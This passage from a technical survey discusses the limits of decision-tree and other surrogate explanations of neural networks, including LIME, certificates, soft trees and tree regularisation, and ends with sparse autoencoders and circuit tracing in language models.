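$$\binom N0+\binom N1+\dots+\binom Nd$$

With 40 units, this comes to 821 for two features and about 1.2 billion for ten. Even Craven and Shavlik's small networks had up to 40 hidden units.

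The converted tree has perfect fidelity on every possible input, including those unlike the test data. Its splits correspond to the network's units, so it is arguably more faithful than a tree fitted to the network's outputs. But a person can't read a billion leaves, and even one path is hard to follow when each split uses a weighted sum of every feature.

An engineer could shrink the tree by deleting the branches that no real input reaches. With 10,000 loan applications, at most 10,000 leaves would remain, but the tree would no longer be exact for other applicants. Replacing the weighted sums with questions about single features would also make the tree inexact, because such questions produce stepped boundaries, and a finite number of steps can't exactly match a slanted line.

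### Gaps that make small trees possible

The staircase is wrong only near the diagonal, so its errors don't matter if no inputs fall there. The triangles of the ten-leaf staircase have sides of length 0.1. If every applicant's income and debt differ by at least 0.1, the tree matches the network exactly.

Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, study how much such gaps help. They scale all *d* features to run from −1 to 1 and call a dataset *r*-separated if every pair of examples with different labels differs by at least 2*r* in some feature. They prove that some tree of depth at most 6*d*/*r* fits all the examples, however many there are. This bound is loose, since with ten yes/no features *r* is 1 and the theorem allows a depth of 60, although no path needs more than ten questions.

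A tree of limited depth can also have a huge number of leaves, and separation alone does not guarantee that a small tree can be accurate. Parity, for example, is *r*-separated with *r* = 1, because two inputs with different outputs must differ in at least one feature. Moshkovitz and colleagues prove that a tree needs a size of at least *γ*2ᵈ to reach an accuracy of 0.5 + *γ* on parity with *d* features. For 20 features and 90% accuracy, that is a size of about 419,000.

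A stronger condition guarantees higher accuracy. Suppose some weighted sum of the features, with weights whose absolute values add up to 1, is at least *γ* for every approved applicant and at most −*γ* for every refused one. This *γ* is called the margin. Moshkovitz and colleagues prove that some question about a single feature then has an accuracy of at least about 1/2 + *γ*/2. In the original loan network, with "yes" as 1, "no" as −1 and a weight of 1/3 on each condition, the margin is 1/3. The theorem therefore guarantees an accuracy of about 67%, and the one-question tree reaches 75%.

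This guarantee holds however common each kind of example is, so it also applies within every group that earlier questions create. A greedy algorithm can always make progress, which is exactly what fails with parity. It reaches an accuracy of 1 − *ε* with a tree of size

$$\left(\frac1\varepsilon\right)^{O(1/\gamma^2)}$$

This formula does not include the number of features, so a tree for a network with hundreds of features can be as small as a tree for one with ten if the margin is the same.

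The formula is still a poor guide to the size of an actual tree. For the loan network at 95% accuracy, it gives a size of about 512 billion even if the hidden constant is 1, but a tree with six leaves matches that network exactly. The margin condition also assumes that a weighted sum can reproduce every output. If it can, an engineer could use that sum as the surrogate instead of a tree.

A list of conditions with points attached is often a shorter way to write such a rule. Moshkovitz and colleagues prove that a number of conditions proportional to log(1/*ε*)/*γ*² is always enough for such a points score, though fewer may do. Their size limit for trees grows exponentially with that number. On the Adult income data, an ordinary tree had about 414 questions and an accuracy of 83%, while a points score from an earlier algorithm had about 15 conditions and an accuracy of 82%. The trade-off was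 worse on the Spambase email data, where the tree had 154 questions and an accuracy of 92%, and the score had 30 conditions and an accuracy of 88%. These figures measure accuracy against true answers, so the results for fidelity to a network could differ.

Wide margins were uncommon in the 13 real datasets that Moshkovitz and colleagues examined. They first removed up to 35% of the examples so that a weighted sum could separate the rest. Four datasets then had margins above 0.1, and six had margins below 0.001. At a margin of 0.001, the exponent in the formula is on the order of a million. Some of the removed examples had nearly the same features as others with a different label. A network gives identical inputs the same output, so its outputs may be easier to separate than the true labels, but an engineer would have to measure this for each network.

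### Three possibilities for any yes/no function

*A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) examines when a shallow tree can approximate a function whatever the distribution of inputs. There are three possible answers, depending on the function and on which questions the tree may use. A network that outputs "yes" for points inside a circle of radius 1 illustrates all three.

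**The function is not approximable.** For some distributions, no tree of any size approximates the function well. Suppose the tree can test only a point's horizontal position, and the data consist of two equally common points, one inside the circle and the other directly above the first but outside the circle. Every tree gives both points the same answer, so it is wrong half the time. A surrogate that can't use one of the network's features may fail for the same reason.

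**The function is approximable but not interpretable.** For each distribution, some tree approximates the function as closely as desired, but for a given accuracy, no single depth is enough for every distribution. If questions can use any straight line, a tree can approximate the circle with a polygon. The closer the points lie to the circle, the more sides the polygon needs, and the points can lie arbitrarily close. An ordinary tree that tests both coordinates has the same problem.

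The function is **uniformly interpretable** if one limit on depth works for every distribution and every level of accuracy. This happens if no points fall in a ring just outside the circle. If the empty ring extends from a radius of 1 to 1.1, the edges of an eight-sided polygon fit inside it, and eight straight-line questions classify every point correctly. If the ring extends only to 1.01, the polygon needs 23 sides.

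Bressan and colleagues prove that there are no cases in between, such as functions whose required depth increases slowly with the desired accuracy. The result holds as long as the set of allowed questions has a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility. Questions about single features and straight-line questions both meet this condition.

The proof supposes that for every distribution, some tree of depth *d* beats guessing by a fixed amount. Some fixed number *r* of such trees then have a majority vote that is right on every input in a finite sample. Replacing each leaf of the first tree with a copy of the second, and so on, combines them into one tree of depth at most *rd*. The number *r* does not depend on the sample or the desired accuracy. A large enough sample then represents the whole distribution as closely as required.

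The resulting tree may be far too deep to read, since combining 100 trees of depth 3 could give a depth of 300. "Interpretable" here means that the depth has a limit, which may be well beyond what a person can use. For example, even the parity function on a fixed ten features is uniformly interpretable, because a tree of depth ten always matches it. Bressan and colleagues also provide no algorithm for finding the trees. Their categories cover every possible distribution, including ones that place all the inputs next to the boundary, while a bank needs a tree that works for its own applicants.

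### Two limits on explanations of any kind

Rao's main theorem applies to every kind of explanation, not only trees. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. If an explanation's complexity is lower than the network's by more than a fixed constant, the two must disagree on at least one input. Otherwise the explanation's shortest program would also compute the network's function, and the network's complexity would be lower than assumed.

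The theorem guarantees only that the surrogate and the network disagree on at least one input. With 50 yes/no features, there are about 10¹⁵ possible inputs, and a surrogate that was wrong on just one of them would satisfy the theorem, though no ordinary test would find the error. Rao also derives a lower limit on the worst-case error, but for yes/no outputs this too means only that at least one answer is wrong.

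Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. This follows if "negligible" means no errors at all. Rao also argues that the error becomes substantial as the network grows more complex than its explanation, but the theorem cited for this gives the same lower limit on error however large the difference in complexity is, so average disagreement could remain tiny. The theorem does support the narrower recommendation that a regulation requiring simple explanations should state how much error it allows.

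Program length also differs from tree size. A very short program can compute ten-feature parity by counting the "yes" answers and checking whether the count is odd, but the exact tree has 1,024 leaves. Rao's theorem therefore can't explain why small trees fail on parity.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, derive a limit that also takes the AI's performance into account. Measured in bits, it is

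$$-\log_2 Q(y\mid x)+b\,|e_x|+2\log_2\!\big(b\,|e_x|+1\big)\;\ge\; C(y\mid x)+c$$

Here *Q(y|x)* is the probability that the AI gives to the correct output *y* for input *x*. The first term is the log-perplexity, which is low when the AI predicts well. The explanation for input *x* has |*eₓ*| characters, each taking up to *b* bits. *C(y|x)* is the length of the shortest program that produces *y* from *x*. The constant *c* is the same for every AI system.

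The inequality assumes that the explanation is completely faithful, meaning that a computer can use it to calculate the AI's output probabilities to any precision. Given those probabilities, a standard code can identify *y* using about −log₂ *Q(y|x)* bits. The explanation and those bits together form a program that produces *y*, so their combined length can't be much less than that of the shortest such program.

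Suzuki and Wang conclude that when an AI performs well on a complex task, no explanation of it can be both readable and completely faithful. A model's own file, for example, is completely faithful but isn't readable. They calculate that a model with seven billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, contains 56 billion bits. A person reading day and night takes in about 4 billion bits of text a year, so reading the file would take 14 years.

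The correct output for the loan network is either "approve" or "refuse", and a very short program can print either word. *C(y|x)* is therefore at most a small constant, so the inequality sets no useful minimum length for the explanation. The same is true of any network that chooses among a few classes, which includes most of the networks that people explain with trees.

For longer outputs such as text, both *C(y|x)* and the log-perplexity can be large. If a question has thousands of equally good answers, even a perfect model gives each one a low probability. The inequality then holds without a long explanation. It requires a long one only when the output is both complex and predictable. Suzuki and Wang give the example of a task whose only correct output is a long string without any pattern. A perfect AI gives that string a probability of 1, so the log-perplexity is zero and the explanation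 must contain nearly all the information in the string. For 1,000 random digits, that is about 3,300 bits.

Language models memorise many facts, so the limit probably applies to them to some extent. How strongly it applies is unknown, because *C(y|x)* can't be computed in general, and Suzuki and Wang see little hope of calculating it for real tasks. They also leave partly faithful explanations for future work, so the theorem doesn't cover a tree with 95% fidelity. They regard surrogates as one reasonable response to the theorem.

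### From worst cases to real networks

Small trees are poor approximations of almost every possible function. Ten yes/no features allow 2¹⁰²⁴ yes/no functions. There are fewer than 2¹⁹⁷ trees with 32 leaves, and each agrees with fewer than 2⁴⁸⁰ functions on at least 90% of inputs. Together, the trees match fewer than 2⁶⁷⁷ functions that closely, which is less than one in 2³⁴⁷ of all the functions. If a trained network were like a function picked at random, fitting a small tree to it would be pointless.

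Networks trained on real tables are much easier to imitate than networks that compute parity. Craven and Shavlik's trees, with at most 15 questions, agreed with their networks on 86% to 96% of test examples. One reason may be that features in real tables are often useful on their own, whereas a question about a single input to parity removes no errors. For example, more debt usually makes repayment less likely whatever the applicant's income, so a single question about debt removes some errors.

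Real inputs also occupy a small part of the space of possible inputs. Rao shows that for smoothly changing functions, the number of boxes depends on the dimension of the region that contains the data. If ten numbers nearly determine all 1,000 measurements, that dimension is about ten. This greatly reduces the number of boxes, but it doesn't ensure that a readable tree exists, because the earlier grid for ten features had over a trillion boxes.

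The theorems are more useful for working out why a particular tree has failed. An engineer can fit trees of increasing depth and plot their fidelity on fresh inputs. If fidelity stays level and then jumps, as it does at depth three for the loan tree, the likely cause is an interaction that the tree can represent only after several questions. If fidelity improves steadily and most remaining disagreements are close decisions, a slanted boundary is more likely. To check for a failure of greedy growth, the engineer can use a search algorithm to fit another tree with the same number of leaves. If its fidelity is much higher, the greedy algorithm missed a better tree.

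## Raising fidelity without growing the tree

Once a tree has as many leaves as its readers can handle, an engineer can raise its fidelity by explaining the network on fewer inputs, allowing more complicated questions, or retraining the network so that a small tree fits it. But a narrower explanation leaves more of the network's behaviour undescribed, a complicated question takes more effort to read, and retraining produces a different network.

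### Explaining one prediction with LIME

LIME explains a single prediction, so its surrogate has to match the network only near one input, *x*. Ribeiro and colleagues define the best explanation as

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\big[L(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)\big],\qquad L=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2$$

Here *z* is a variation on the input, and *z′* is a list of which parts of the original remain in it. The weight π*ₓ*(*z*) makes close variations count for more, and Ω(*g*) penalises complexity. For text and images, the procedure is:

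1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of an email or patches of similar pixels in a photograph.
2. Create variations by deleting random words or greying out random patches.
3. Run the network on every variation.
4. Give each variation a weight of exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is its distance from the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
5. Select at most *K* parts and fit a linear model to them.

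Ω is zero for up to *K* parts and infinite for more, so it sets a hard limit rather than a gradual penalty. The explanation is the surrogate's coefficients, the numbers that multiply each part.

Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that separates newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94% of test posts correctly, but LIME's explanation of one prediction gave high importance to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The model had learned a quirk of the dataset that its accuracy did not reveal.

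The loan network shows what a local explanation leaves out. Suppose a refused applicant has a steady income but neither low debt nor a clean record. A linear surrogate fitted to this applicant and the three who differ in one fact has a coefficient of 1 for low debt, 1 for a clean record and 0 for income. It fits all four cases exactly because it has four adjustable numbers. The applicant learns correctly that either improvement would be enough. But if they concluded that income doesn't matter, and left their job while paying off the debt, they would be refused again. Fitted to all eight cases equally, the surrogate gives each condition a coefficient of 0.5 and has an R² of 0.75.

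Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the parts may not suit the question. For example, no set of patches can explain a network that labels a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tone. The network may also be too nonlinear for a linear model to fit, even close to the input. They suggest measuring the surrogate's fidelity on the variations of the input and showing it to the user.

### Choosing how much to cover

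LIME gives a variation at a distance of σ a weight of 0.37 and one at twice that distance a weight of 0.02, so σ largely determines the explanation's coverage. Changing σ can reverse the meaning of a coefficient.

For example, suppose a network takes one input, *x*, and outputs *x*³ − *x*. To explain the output at *x* = 0, an engineer fits a straight line to points spread evenly between −*r* and *r*. The best-fitting line has slope 3*r*²/5 − 1.

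| Radius *r* | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.85 | 0.99 |
| 1 | −0.40 | 0.70 |
| 1.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 0.64 |

Raising *x* lowers the output close to zero but mostly raises it over a wide range. At a radius of 1.29 the two effects cancel, and the slope wrongly indicates that *x* has no influence. Fidelity also doesn't fall steadily as coverage grows, so an engineer who tested only the two largest radii would think the wider one was better in every respect.

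As described earlier, Poyiadzi and colleagues found a similar reversal with a real network. To check that it was not a sampling accident, they fitted 500 surrogates at each radius, each to a fresh sample of 200 points, and the average coefficient still changed sign.

They also fitted trees to a network trained on ring-shaped data. With no limit on size, the trees kept good fidelity at every radius and needed fewer splits as the radius shrank. On a diabetes dataset, linear surrogates for smaller neighbourhoods had higher fidelity and tended to need fewer features.

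Poyiadzi and colleagues conclude that users should see a range of neighbourhoods instead of one the method fixed in advance. An engineer could also set a minimum fidelity and a maximum size, then look for the widest region where a surrogate satisfies both. Most readers can't interpret a value of σ, so the explanation should describe that region in terms they can check, such as "applicants with a steady income and debts below $10,000".

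### A local tree for several classes

LIME explains each class separately. If a network gives a photograph a 60% probability of "dog" and 30% of "cat", the user gets two lists of patches, and the same patch may count in favour of both. *LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) instead fits one tree to the probabilities of several classes together. Each leaf holds a probability for each of these classes, so the user can see how removing a patch shifts the prediction from one class to another.

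The questions in such a tree are about recognisable parts, for example "is the patch with the ears visible?", which avoids the problem of splitting on single pixels. But the patches belong to one photograph, so the tree can't explain predictions for other photographs.

A tree can also represent interactions between patches that a linear surrogate misses. With *d* patches there are 2*ᵈ* variations of the image, and a tree with one leaf per variation matches the network on all of them. For ten patches, that tree has 1,024 leaves. An exact tree is therefore possible when explaining a single image, but it may be too large to read.

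### One path of a tree too large to build

A person who wants to understand one decision needs only one path of a tree. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, use this fact to explain networks that no readable tree can imitate. Their explanation is a small set of features whose values almost settle the output, which they call a certificate. A set *C* is a certificate for input *x* with error ε if

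$$\Pr_{y}\big[f(y)\neq f(x)\;\big|\;y_C=x_C\big]\le\varepsilon$$

If we keep the features in *C* unchanged and draw all the others at random, the network's output changes with probability at most ε.

A certificate can be much shorter than a tree. For example, the loan network approves anyone who meets at least five of nine conditions. The exact tree has 252 leaves, but any five conditions that an approved applicant meets guarantee approval. If a certificate lists only four, the chance of refusal is 3%, because the applicant would have to fail all five remaining conditions. If it lists three, the chance is 11%.

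To find a certificate, Blanc and colleagues' algorithm follows one path through an imaginary tree and works out each question only when it gets there:

1. Estimate the network's noise sensitivity, which is how often the output changes when each feature has a small chance of being drawn again at random.
2. Find the feature that would reduce this sensitivity most if its value were fixed.
3. Add that feature to the certificate and fix it at the value it has in *x*.
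4. Repeat the first three steps for the remaining features until the path reaches a set length.
5. Run the network on random inputs that share the fixed values, and return the certificate only if the output rarely differs.

A full tree of depth 20 has more than a million leaves, but this procedure works out just 20 of its questions.

Choosing features by noise sensitivity also avoids a failure of simpler searches. Anchors, a 2018 method by LIME's creators, repeatedly adds the feature that most increases the certificate's precision. It can fail, as greedy tree growth does, on the ten-feature network that approves when exactly one of the first two features is "yes", because fixing any single feature leaves the precision at 50%. If each feature has a 10% chance of being redrawn, the noise sensitivity is 9.5%. Fixing either of the first two features reduces it to 5%, and fixing any other has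 no effect.

Blanc and colleagues prove a limit on the size of the certificates their algorithm finds for most inputs. The limit depends on the error allowed, the share of inputs on which the algorithm may fail, and the average size of the network's smallest exact certificates, but not on the total number of features. It is far too loose to predict real sizes. For the original loan network, where two conditions always settle the decision, allowing 10% error and a 10% failure rate gives a limit of more than 10⁵⁸ features, even with the hidden constants set to 1.

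The guarantee also requires yes/no features and assumes that all combinations of them are equally likely. Real loan applications violate the second assumption because income, age and employment vary together. An engineer can still use the algorithm on such data, but should check each certificate against realistic applicants. Some networks, such as one that computes parity, have no short certificates.

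Certificates from this algorithm have an advantage over separate LIME explanations because they are all paths of the same tree. If two applicants' explanations begin with the same questions and then diverge, the first difference shows where the network started to treat them differently. An engineer can also build the top few layers of the tree as a partial global summary. *Proofs as Explanations* (2025) describes later research into how few queries are needed to certify a prediction when the function is monotone, as the loan network is.

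### Slanted and soft questions

A tree can cover all inputs and stay small if each question tests several features at once. A slanted question does this by comparing a weighted sum of features with a threshold. For example, the single question "is income minus debt above zero?" replaces the staircase of single-feature questions that an ordinary tree needs.

A soft question sends an input down both branches with different probabilities. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, combined the two ideas. In their trees, the probability of taking the right-hand branch is

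$$p(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

where *w* holds one learned number per feature, *b* shifts the threshold, and β controls how sharp the question is. Suppose *w·x* + *b* equals income minus debt and an applicant's difference is 0.05. With β at 20, the applicant goes right with a probability of 73%. With β at 200, the probability is almost 100%, as in an ordinary tree.

A tree with soft questions can be trained by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, because a small change to a question changes the output only slightly. The engineer chooses the tree's size, and training then adjusts all the questions at once instead of choosing them one by one from the top. Frosst and Hinton added a penalty for questions that send nearly all inputs the same way, because training tended to get stuck without it.

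They trained each tree first on the true answers alone and then with help from a network's predictions. The table gives accuracy.

| Dataset | Depth | Soft tree alone | Soft tree taught by networks | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 8 | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Connect-4 | 8 | 78.63% | 80.60% | – |
| Letters | 9 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% |

Teaching closed about half of the accuracy gap between the tree and the network on MNIST, but only a sixth on the letters dataset, where the teacher was a group of networks. Frosst and Hinton didn't report fidelity, but the MNIST accuracies imply it was between 96.0% and 97.6%. The ordinary depth-8 tree that Liu and colleagues trained on a different network's logits classified only 81.25% of digits correctly, so richer questions can make a large difference at the same depth.

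Much of the complexity has moved from the tree into its questions. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and each question multiplies each one by a learned number, so a path of eight questions involves 6,272 numbers. For images, a person can view each question's numbers as a picture. One question near the bottom of a smaller tree separates 3 from 8, and its picture highlights the two places where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. The first question in the Connect-4 tree separates games with pieces near the edges from games with pieces in the centre.

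Tabular data has no such picture, so a question such as "is 0.4 × income − 0.7 × debt + 0.2 × years employed above 0.1?" is hard to interpret, and a path with eight of them is harder still. An engineer can make the questions easier to interpret by allowing only two features in each and choosing combinations with a natural meaning, such as income minus debt.

A soft tree is also hard to explain if its prediction averages the answers of all the leaves, because every question then contributes to it, and a depth-8 tree has 255 questions. Frosst and Hinton therefore used only the leaf with the highest probability, which reduced accuracy slightly but left a single path to explain.

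### Neural decision trees inside LIME

*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) uses soft trees as local surrogates. The method fits an ordinary tree to LIME's variations and rewrites it as a small neural network, with one unit for each question and one for each leaf. It then replaces the hard yes/no answers with smooth ones and fine-tunes the result to match the target network. The fine-tuning is needed because smoothing alone distorted the tree's decision boundary in the paper's illustration.

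They tested the method on eight datasets, explaining networks with four hidden layers. The table gives the average R² between each surrogate and the network over the variations. GLIME is a version of LIME that keeps a linear surrogate but samples variations differently.

| Dataset | Linear | Ordinary tree | Neural tree | GLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 | 0.825 |
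| Iris | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 | 0.640 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 | 0.420 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.510 |
| Covertype | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 | 0.590 |
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 | 0.465 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 | 0.907 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 | 0.913 |

The neural tree scored 0.07 to 0.36 higher than the ordinary tree on all eight datasets, but it didn't always beat linear surrogates. Standard LIME did better on Ames Housing, and GLIME, a version of LIME with a different sampling method, had the highest score on both Ames Housing and Breast Cancer. A different sampling method is therefore worth trying before a more complicated surrogate. Five of the neural tree's scores were below 0.8, so even a flexible local surrogate can miss much of what a network does.

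Bouyahia and Kalogeratos also varied the number of hidden layers in the network. They report that with three or more, the linear surrogate's R² often fell below 0.2 and the ordinary tree's R² levelled off or dropped, while the neural tree's stayed clearly higher. How far R² falls probably depends on training details, since no linear surrogate averaged below 0.24 in the main experiment, which used four hidden layers.

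When Bouyahia and Kalogeratos repeated the procedure with new random variations, the neural tree's explanations varied more than the ordinary tree's. They measured the similarity between runs on a scale where 1 means that the features' relative importance stayed the same. On Digits, the neural tree scored 0.816 and the ordinary tree 0.961. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that this variation could raise the chance that one of the explanations is especially faithful. That doesn't help an applicant much, because they receive only one explanation and can't tell whether it is a good one.

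They also say that neural trees remain readable because a person can still trace a path from the first question to a leaf, but their settings make this doubtful. A hard question returns 1 or −1, while theirs returns tanh(*x* − *α*), where *α* is the threshold. If features run from 0 to 1, an input 0.1 above the threshold gets about 0.1 and an input 0.1 below it gets about −0.1. Unless fine-tuning makes the questions much sharper, many leaves contribute to each prediction, and the path shown to the reader is only part of the calculation. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos did not test the explanations on people.

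An engineer can check for this problem by turning the soft questions back into hard ones and measuring fidelity again. If the reader will see a set of yes/no rules, the fidelity of those rules is the figure to report.

### Training the network to suit a small tree

All the methods so far treat the network as fixed. But networks with different weights can be equally accurate, and a small tree may imitate some of them better than others. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, search for such networks during training, with a method called tree regularisation. It minimises

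$$\lambda\,\Omega(W)+\sum_{n}\text{loss}\big(y_n,\hat y_n(W)\big)$$

where *W* stands for all the network's weights, the loss measures its errors on the true answers, and Ω(*W*) measures how large a tree it takes to imitate the network. To calculate Ω, the method fits a tree to the network's current outputs and takes the average number of questions on the path of an input. Wu and colleagues prefer this average to the total number of questions because it doesn't penalise a tree heavily for using long paths on a few unusual cases.

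For the loan network, the exact tree needs two questions in half of the eight cases and three in the other half, so Ω is 2.5. Suppose the true answers follow the same two-out-of-three rule, the loss is the share of wrong decisions, and λ is 0.2. A network that applies the rule scores 0.2 × 2.5, or 0.5. A network that uses only income scores 0.25 + 0.2, or 0.45, which is lower, so training would favour it. Its one-question tree would have perfect fidelity, but the network would be wrong about a quarter of applicants. A small enough λ would make training favour the full rule instead.

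Gradient descent can't use Ω directly. A tiny change in the network's weights usually leaves the fitted tree unchanged and occasionally changes its shape abruptly, so Ω has no useful gradient. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second, small network to estimate Ω from the main network's weights. They train it on sets of weights, typically 50 for toy problems and 100 for real ones, each paired with the average path length of the tree fitted for those weights. The estimate changes smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can reduce it along with the loss. As the main network changes, old examples become less relevant, so they are replaced with recent ones.

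On a toy problem with a curved boundary between two classes, tree regularisation produced networks with stepped boundaries, so a small tree could match them.

Wu and colleagues then trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, on hospital records of 11,786 patients with sepsis, records of 53,236 patients with HIV, and speech recordings. They compared tree regularisation with L1 and L2 penalties, the standard ways of discouraging large weights. The table shows the gain in AUC from tree regularisation between networks whose imitating trees have the same average path length.

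| Task | Average path length | Gain in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis outcomes | 2–10 | 0.05–0.10 |
| HIV: low CD4 cell count | 10–15 | 0.03–0.15 |
| HIV: poor adherence to treatment | 19–25 | 0.03–0.05 |
| Speech: recognising stop consonants | 20–30 | 0.05–0.10 |

The regularised networks were usually also more accurate than standalone trees with similar path lengths. However, some of these paths are long. Wu and colleagues claim that a person can work through up to 25 questions by hand, but this is little evidence that a non-expert would. On the adherence task, every method did poorly with shorter paths.

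A sepsis specialist examined two of the trees and found the one for mechanical ventilation sensible because it used measures of breathing. The tree for deaths in hospital predicted high mortality for some young patients without organ failure and low mortality for others with organ failure, which prompted ideas about what was missing from the data.

The trees agreed with their networks on 81% to 93% of test examples, depending on the task. Wu and colleagues don't compare these figures with those of a trivial tree, which could also agree often when an outcome such as death is rare. The AUC figures are also for the networks, and Eshbaugh's experiments suggest the trees may not share the networks' advantage. A hospital that adopts a regularised network should therefore measure the extracted tree's accuracy too.

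Tree regularisation adds little to training time. On the speech data, a pass through the training set took 2,116 seconds with an L2 penalty, and a pass that included retraining the estimator took 3,977 seconds. Wu and colleagues retrained the estimator only once every 25 passes, so the average pass took 2,191 seconds. The greater restriction is that only the network's developer can use the method, so it does not help an outside auditor.

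Sometimes no accurate network resembles a single small tree. For these cases, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) divide the inputs into regions that experts already recognise, such as surgical and non-surgical patients in intensive care, and penalise the size of a separate tree for each region (*Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*). Doctors know the boundaries of these regions, unlike those of a LIME neighbourhood, so they can tell which patients each explanation covers. The total amount to read may not shrink. If a bank divided the loan network's applicants by income, it would need two trees with three leaves each, the same six leaves as before, but an applicant or a loan officer would have to read only one tree.

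## Explaining language models through simpler parts

The surrogates described so far use inputs such as income, debt or a patch of a photograph. A large language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. An engineer could fit a tree to these predictions, with questions such as "is the sixth word 'Sally'?", but the tree would have to be enormous to capture even simple behaviour.

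Suppose a text mentions a visit to Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". A language model with only two layers can predict "Sally" by finding the earlier "Aunt" and copying the word after it. If there are 1,000 possible names and 50 possible positions, a tree that locates the name and then identifies it has 50,000 leaves. Any tree needs at least 1,000, because each leaf gives one answer. A tree can ignore position by testing whether "Sally" appears anywhere in the text, but this fails if the text also mentions Uncle Bob.

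Addition is as hard for a tree as parity, because changing any one digit changes the answer. An exact tree that tests one digit at a time therefore needs a leaf for each of the 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99.

Researchers therefore look inside the model for simpler parts and study how those parts combine. They usually do this for one prompt at a time and accept partial explanations, since the limit on completely faithful ones is stricter for long text than for yes/no decisions.

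### A charge for every active part

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation, which it updates layer by layer. The individual numbers are often hard to interpret. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than there are numbers in the list, so the concepts overlap.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Researchers call these patterns features, but they are internal to the model, unlike input features such as income. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains, training penalises the autoencoder when too many of its units are active at once. A common form of the objective is

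$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i a_i$$

where *x* is the activation, *x̂* is the reconstruction and *aᵢ* is the strength of internal feature *i*. The first term measures infidelity and the second measures complexity, as in the objective for choosing a tree.

A transcoder has a similar objective but imitates a step of the computation. It receives the input to one of the model's components and tries to reproduce that component's output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a version that covers many layers at once for Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Its objective is

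$$\sum_{\ell}\lVert \hat y^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W_i^{\ell}\rVert\,a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

Here *y* is the true output at layer *ℓ*, *ŷ* is the reconstruction, *W* holds the weights that carry an internal feature's effect to later layers, and *c* is a constant. The function tanh starts at 0 and levels off at 1, so each strongly active feature adds about λ to the loss however strong it is, much like a fixed penalty for each leaf in a decision tree.

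The penalty applies only to active features, and the full dictionary of features can be very large. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The corresponding figures for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, were 30 million features, 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%. The equivalent for a decision tree would be to limit the length of a path but not the number of leaves.

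A larger dictionary reduces the error, but its features are narrower. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no single feature that was active on all of them. Explaining when the model outputs "during" therefore requires combining several features.

Reconstruction errors can also matter more than they appear to. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a language model usually reduced its performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. Researchers often used a more flattering score, which compares the increase in loss (the model's prediction error) caused by the autoencoder with the increase caused by deleting the activations entirely. Deletion does so much damage that almost any reconstruction scores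 well. For example, if the autoencoder raises the loss from 2 to 2.4 and deletion raises it from 2 to 10, the autoencoder scores 95%.

### Circuit tracing

Most language models alternate between attention, which moves information between tokens, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each token. Ameisen and colleagues built a "replacement model" by replacing all the MLPs with their transcoder and leaving attention unchanged.

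On the 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original model in 50% of cases. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. Even so, the replacement is a poor global surrogate. Its errors compound because a mistake in an early layer gives later layers inputs unlike those in the transcoder's training data.

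For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement as follows:

1. Run the original model and record its attention patterns and the factors it uses to rescale activations.
2. Run the replacement with these recorded values held fixed.
3. At every layer and token, add an error term equal to the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's.

The corrected version matches the original exactly on that prompt. It is also simple enough to trace, because each internal feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. Each contribution is the source's strength multiplied by a fixed weight. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows.

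For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In its graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" lead to features that promote the letters D, A and G, and these lead to a feature for "DAG". To test this, the researchers reversed the "Digital" features inside the original model, and the features for output beginning "DA" weakened, as expected from the graph.

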